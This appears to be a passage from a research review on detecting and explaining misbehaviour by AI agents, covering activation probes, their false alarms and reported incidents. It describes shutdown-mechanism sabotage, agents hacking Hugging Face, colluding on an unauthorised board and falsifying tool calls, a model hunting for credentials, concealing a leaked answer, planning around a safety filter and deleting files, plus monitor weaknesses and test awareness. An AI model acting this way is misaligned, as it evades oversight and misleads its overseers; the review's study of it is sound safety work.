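Neither remedy did as much for multi-turn attacks. In these conversations, the harmful purpose emerges over several turns, so there may be no ten-token window that reveals it. The moving-average probe caught 95% of the attacks but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations, which suggests that it mostly detected the subject of security. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so we can't tell whether the main cause of the weaker results is the design of the probes or the lack of examples.

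### Probes against language models

Dilution also affects language models that read the text. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the Gemini models in the test, missed over half of the long attacks. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six language models that screen text for unsafe content. As harmless filler lengthened the text from 250 to 32,000 tokens, their attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, attention to it rose, so the filler caused the drop, not the length itself.

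Gemini 2.5 Flash handled long texts well. On Kramár and colleagues' combined error measure, which penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, it scored 2.0% and the windowed probe scored 2.6%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

The two can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and that passing on about 8% of prompts gave the lowest error. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

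### When averaging is the better choice

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical symptoms. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, including real dialogues, medical notes and requests that involve tools. None of the texts exceeded 4,000 tokens.

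Of the six pooling methods compared, the mean and two weighted averages did best. Taking the maximum did worse on most datasets, and using only the last token did consistently badly. These results differ from the Gemini result partly because the texts were shorter, but also because the probes were detecting a different property. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a harmful request can be a single sentence. A team therefore has to know how the property it wants to detect is distributed over a text before it can choose a pooling method.

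The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, they caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe is better suited to be an initial filter than the only monitor. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would run noticeably improved the probe.

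Their cost estimates show how the saving grows with length. For a text of S tokens, an attention probe needs about 16,000 × S arithmetic operations, provided that the activations are already available. Llama 3.3 70B, run separately as a classifier, needs about

1.4 × 10¹¹ × S + 1.3 × 10⁶ × S².

By these formulas, the language model takes about 9 million times as much computation as the probe at 4,000 tokens and 17 million times as much at 100,000, where the squared term makes up almost half of the model's total. Attention pooling doesn't add another squared term because, as Kramár and colleagues show, the probe can keep running totals of its weights and weighted scores and update them with each new token.

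### Many readings in one run

Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on prompts and did not examine whether they could flag a model's own output partway through. Monitoring an agent requires this. It is usually done by reading the probe at every step, but the scores can be erratic. In reasoning traces, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that single-token scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running mean was smooth but responded less and less as the trace grew. Keeping the highest value so far in each dimension of the activation gave a stable signal that could still rise or fall.

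Taking more readings also raises the chance of a false alarm, just as scoring more tokens does. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per reading becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent readings and 64% over twenty. AUC doesn't show this, because it measures how well a probe ranks individual readings and doesn't set an alarm threshold.

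Gao tested probes on a Qwen2.5-7B agent in AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results. After the agent read such an instruction, the probes predicted whether the agent would obey it. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. A probe on averaged activations had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. A probe on the last token's activation detected 53% at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, but the actual false-alarm rate was 19%. These figures are rough because they come from one small model with 38 positive cases.

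Setting a reliable threshold for whole runs takes many harmless runs. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, one needs at least

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. That is 59 for a rate of 5% and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Short prompts are easy to collect in such numbers, but 3,000 long agent runs are expensive, and a change to the agent's tools or instructions may make the threshold invalid.

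*AgentDecept* (2026) found a similar gap between ranking and detection. It replayed runs by Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and used a probe on that model to detect falsified statements, with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the runs that contained a falsification, and at 1% it caught 19%. At a rate of 2% per turn, 64% of runs with 50 independent neutral turns would have at least one false alarm.

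Broader training data may help more than a better pooling rule. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a large set of statements that a model believed to be false, taken from sources ranging from written conversations to agent runs. On long runs from SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by agents, the strongest probes beat text-reading monitors that cost orders of magnitude more. Larger training sets and more flexible probes both improved the results.

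### An alarm without a reason

A probe can flag a run without showing why the agent behaved as it did, and it may respond to something other than the behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), probes for deception in Llama 3.3 70B had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but partly responded to text that was merely about deception. The direction a probe reads can also change its meaning during a long conversation, as the factuality direction did.

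With windowed pooling, an investigator can at least see which passage produced the high score. But as with the web agent's probe, the investigator can't tell from the score whether the probe detected a cause of the behaviour or a circumstance that often accompanies it.

Probes also need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their examples, and they acknowledge that the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. They also warn that choosing the concepts in advance leaves blind spots.

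Gao points out that a model's activations follow entirely from its input. A probe that reads the activations therefore has no information that the text lacks, and a perfect reader of the same input could predict at least as well. No reader is perfect in practice, so some researchers measure a probe by how much it improves a monitor that already reads the transcript.

Many safeguards can work without an explanation. Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language model. The probe averages its scores over a sliding window during training, so that one odd token is not enough to mark a whole exchange as suspicious. In a trial,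 the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a language model on everything.

Such a system only has to decide whether to withhold a reply, so an accurate score is enough. An accurate score is also enough to decide whether to pause an agent before it deletes a file. Repairing the agent requires knowing whether the fault lies in its instructions, a misleading tool result or the model itself, which the score doesn't show.

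## Finding out why an agent misbehaved

After a probe flags an agent, someone still has to find out why it acted as it did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a model that puts a security hole into the code of an important monitoring system. The faulty code could look the same whether the model was confused or scheming, meaning that it deliberately worked against its developers. If it was scheming, the developers need to raise the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly. If it was only confused, they should still take precautions but don't need to raise the alarm.

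Researchers can investigate why an agent misbehaved by varying its prompt, reading the record of what it did and wrote, or examining its activations.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Its paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that sometimes sabotaged the mechanism.

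The models might value their own survival, or they might just be trying to finish the task without knowing which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested these explanations in a similar environment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model requests maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. Along with the third problem, it gets a notice that its next request will shut down the machine. If it obeys, it can't submit its answers. The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

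| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

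OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 episodes each.

The 7% figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was. In many of the other episodes, the agent submitted early or saved the answers, which Palisade would not have counted because it counted only successful sabotage.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the second explanation. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its work. It also often wondered whether the notice was part of the real puzzle. A language model found this suspicion in 33% of the non-compliant episodes under the original instructions and in 89% of those with the warning. The warning eliminated nearly all the failures in which Gemini took the notice at face value (from about 620 to 20), but only about half of those in which it suspected a puzzle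 (from about 310 to 140).

### What the prompts rule out

The last version in the table is the best evidence against a strong drive to survive, because such a drive should persist after the maths problems are finished. The threat of replacement is a weaker test because Rajamanoharan and Nanda added it to instructions that already produced full compliance, so it could only have revealed a drive strong enough to override an explicit order. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a true failure rate of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of producing none in 1,000 episodes.

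The third version also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the researchers had noticed that it sometimes treated making no request as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to obey, rather than from the other change.

Palisade's own follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, found that clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own. They take this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording. But in its strongest prompt, Palisade told the models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", so ambiguity about priorities can't easily explain any resistance that remained under that prompt. The follow-up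 also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when the user gave it.

Readers of the post suggested that a model with no wish to survive may still reason that it can't finish its task if someone shuts it down. One commenter argued that this reasoning is what makes capable agents dangerous, since it applies to almost any goal, and that the explicit instructions had merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that a goal from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task, because developers can limit it with another instruction. Both accept the results, but they disagree about what would happen with a goal that came from training, which none of these prompts tested.

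### Reading the record of a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out what the agents were doing and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

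They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning and often ran to many millions of tokens. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many could not solve their tasks in the required way. They had found other ways to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

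To study motives, the investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of the attackers, all of which had joined in the busiest hour. The labels could overlap:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so these counts can't show which mattered more. The investigators therefore used a second set of labels for each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. They note that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

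The agents' reasoning shows more clearly that they knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. The agents were confused about the scoring but not about the limits of their task, so neither "scheming" nor "confused" describes them well.

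### How far to trust the record

No team could read this much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and saw that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they can't rule that out.

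In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified some tool calls to try to fool the imagined scorer, so the recorded command or output did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

The choice of transcripts mattered too. During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set contained over 90%.

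The most important limitation in determining motive is that the investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't do what Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. A good test would take an agent's transcript from just before it joined the attack, add a statement that no scorer will read the transcript, and see whether the agent still joins. Without such a test, the conclusion about motive depends on the agents' own account of their reasons.

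Even correctly identifying an agent's motive doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. Wijk and colleagues didn't study training, but they mention a researcher's suggestion that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations.

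### Patterns across thousands of runs

Behavioural studies can also compare many ordinary failures. *TRACE*, a 2026 analysis by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, covers around 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. It sorts failures by whether they occur in planning and choosing actions, in monitoring progress, or in judging the outcome. It then links each type to a skill, such as keeping track of the current state, correcting mistakes or following a policy. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families.

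This analysis tells a developer what to work on, and it covers more runs than most internal methods could. It also includes commercial models whose activations outsiders can't examine. But saying that an agent failed because it tracks state poorly partly restates the failure. The model may never have attended to the relevant tool result, or it may have read the result correctly and then not used it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recommend training with feedback on individual steps, which might help in either case.

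Large samples can also correct misleading patterns. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by coding agents. Longer runs failed more often overall, as others had reported, but among tasks of similar difficulty they failed less often. Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures. The extra steps can be useful work, and the study found that gathering context and checking results distinguished successful runs from failed ones. A researcher who looked inside the model for the reason long contexts cause failure might therefore have been trying to explain an effect that didn't exist.

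### A search for credentials

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is one of the richest sources of evidence about what happens inside a model during real agent runs. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model. The experiments used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version misbehaves less.

In one run, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no credentials for signing, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a program that supervised it.

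Anthropic measured SAE features throughout the run. A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected other running programs, and strengthened as the search continued. A feature for unsafe and risky code peaked when the model proposed reading the program's memory. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback were active after each error. Anthropic infers that the model registered the risk, and speculates that its drive to meet the user's goal outweighed that risk.

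Anthropic tested the feature for unsafe and risky code by steering it at different strengths and generating many new continuations of the run. When the feature was weakened, the model no longer considered inspecting other programs and tried to do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced these inspections, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other runs, moderate strengthening made the misbehaviour more common, while further strengthening led mostly to refusals. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky idea and disapproval of it.

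This is good evidence that the feature influences the decision. It also shows why reading the feature alone is not enough, since a high value could precede either the risky action or a refusal. The transcript already showed the search and a plausible reason for it, the user's remark. The internal evidence adds that the model represented the risk while it carried on. But the steering did not test Anthropic's explanation of why it carried on. To test that, researchers could remove the user's remark, or tell the model that it may stop if credentials are missing, and see whether it still searches.

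### An answer seen by accident

In another run, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without saying how it had found it. It also widened its stated margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

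No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose the margin of error. Anthropic concludes that the leak was probably an accident and the concealment was not. It reports no steering for this run.

The features do little to explain the concealment, because the model had written down its reason. They are more useful for explaining the search, since the same query could have been a mistake or a pretext. But the absence of cheating features before the search is strong evidence of a mistake only if those features reliably activate when the model is using a pretext. Researchers could test this by telling the model to obtain the answer under a pretext and checking whether the features are active before it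 searches. If they are, their absence in the original run would mean much more.

In a third run, a safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions can include invented details, but they suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as a sign that the model represented getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. Someone who saw only the label "secrecy" might have concluded that the model had bad intentions.

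### Calm before a destructive action

The system card describes an experiment on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before the destructive action and had the model continue them many times. The model was less likely to do damage when it stopped to think first.

Steering with vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model think less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active, on average, before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think in a similar run.

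A person reading the transcripts would probably not have guessed this, and because the steering results match ordinary runs, the evidence is stronger than a few active features in a single run. The practical benefit is less clear, because the emotion vectors seem to work largely by changing how much the model thinks, which is visible in the transcript. Developers could compare steering with simply requiring the agent to write out the risks before it deletes anything.

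### When the model recognises a test

Behavioural experiments are less informative if the model notices it is in one. Anthropic looked for this in simulated conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour, using both the verbalizer and what the model wrote. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, and in most of these the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the percentages are rough.

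Anthropic then suppressed directions related to test awareness, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but remained below the normal level of two earlier Claude models. The tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. This would have been hard to show by varying the prompt, because a new prompt may also look like a test. The shutdown study has the same weakness, since Gemini often suspected that the scenario was a puzzle and may not have believed that anyone would replace it.

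Much of the evidence about motives also comes from written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team considers it surprisingly useful for monitoring, especially on complex tasks, but fragile. If training rewards harmless-looking reasoning, the reasoning may stop reflecting what the model is doing. Future models might also reason in vectors instead of words, leaving no text to read. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to falsify their tool calls but showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. The investigation would have been much harder if they had altered it. Macar and colleagues showed, using misleading hints, that a model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without trying to hide anything.

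### Which method to try first

Google DeepMind's team wants interpretability research to start from a safety problem and use a model's internals where standard techniques fail. They think interpretability is good at finding qualitative insights but poor at giving complete or precise explanations, so they aim to collect enough evidence about one hypothesis in one incident rather than prove that a model is safe in general. They also regard finding the few forward passes that matter in a long run as an unsolved problem.

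The shutdown study fits this approach. Reading the agent's reasoning suggested a hypothesis, and a few prompt changes tested it. Tracing the decision with attribution graphs would have taken far more work, and the graphs might still have missed the conflict between instructions.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made the opposite case for their graphs in 2025, arguing that simpler tools find only what researchers already suspect. The system card partly supports this argument. The features came from an SAE trained without a list of concepts to find, and the emotion result was unexpected. But when Anthropic screened training transcripts on a large scale, it mainly used features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception. It flagged transcripts in which one of these features was unusually strong, had a language model sort them, and read the worst by hand. The emotion vectors were also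 on a list of candidates that the researchers chose to test. In these investigations, Anthropic used the SAE mostly as a source of ready-made probes.

The work on destructive actions suggests a way to combine internal and behavioural study. Researchers can read the transcript to find the action, generate repeated continuations to see what makes it more likely, and steer the model at that point to test an internal explanation. This works best when the mistake happens close to the harm, because they have to know where to cut off the transcript.

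For questions about training, searching the training data is much simpler than analysing the model's features and has sometimes worked better. Anthropic found that cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour became more common in the later stages of training. The researchers had difficulty tracing this to particular features, partly because a feature's effect could change as training went on. In some cases they found a likely source by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehaviour.

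Internal evidence would be most useful where rival explanations predict the same behaviour. In the shutdown study, a model with no drive to avoid shutdown would comply with a clear instruction, but so would one whose drive gives way to that instruction. One reader of the post proposed looking for an "avoid shutdown" direction in the activations and comparing how active it is across prompts. If the direction stayed strongly active while the model complied, and weakening it reduced resistance under the original instructions, that would suggest the clearer instruction overrides a drive to avoid shutdown. As with the deception probes, researchers would first have to check that the direction doesn't simply respond to text about shutdowns.
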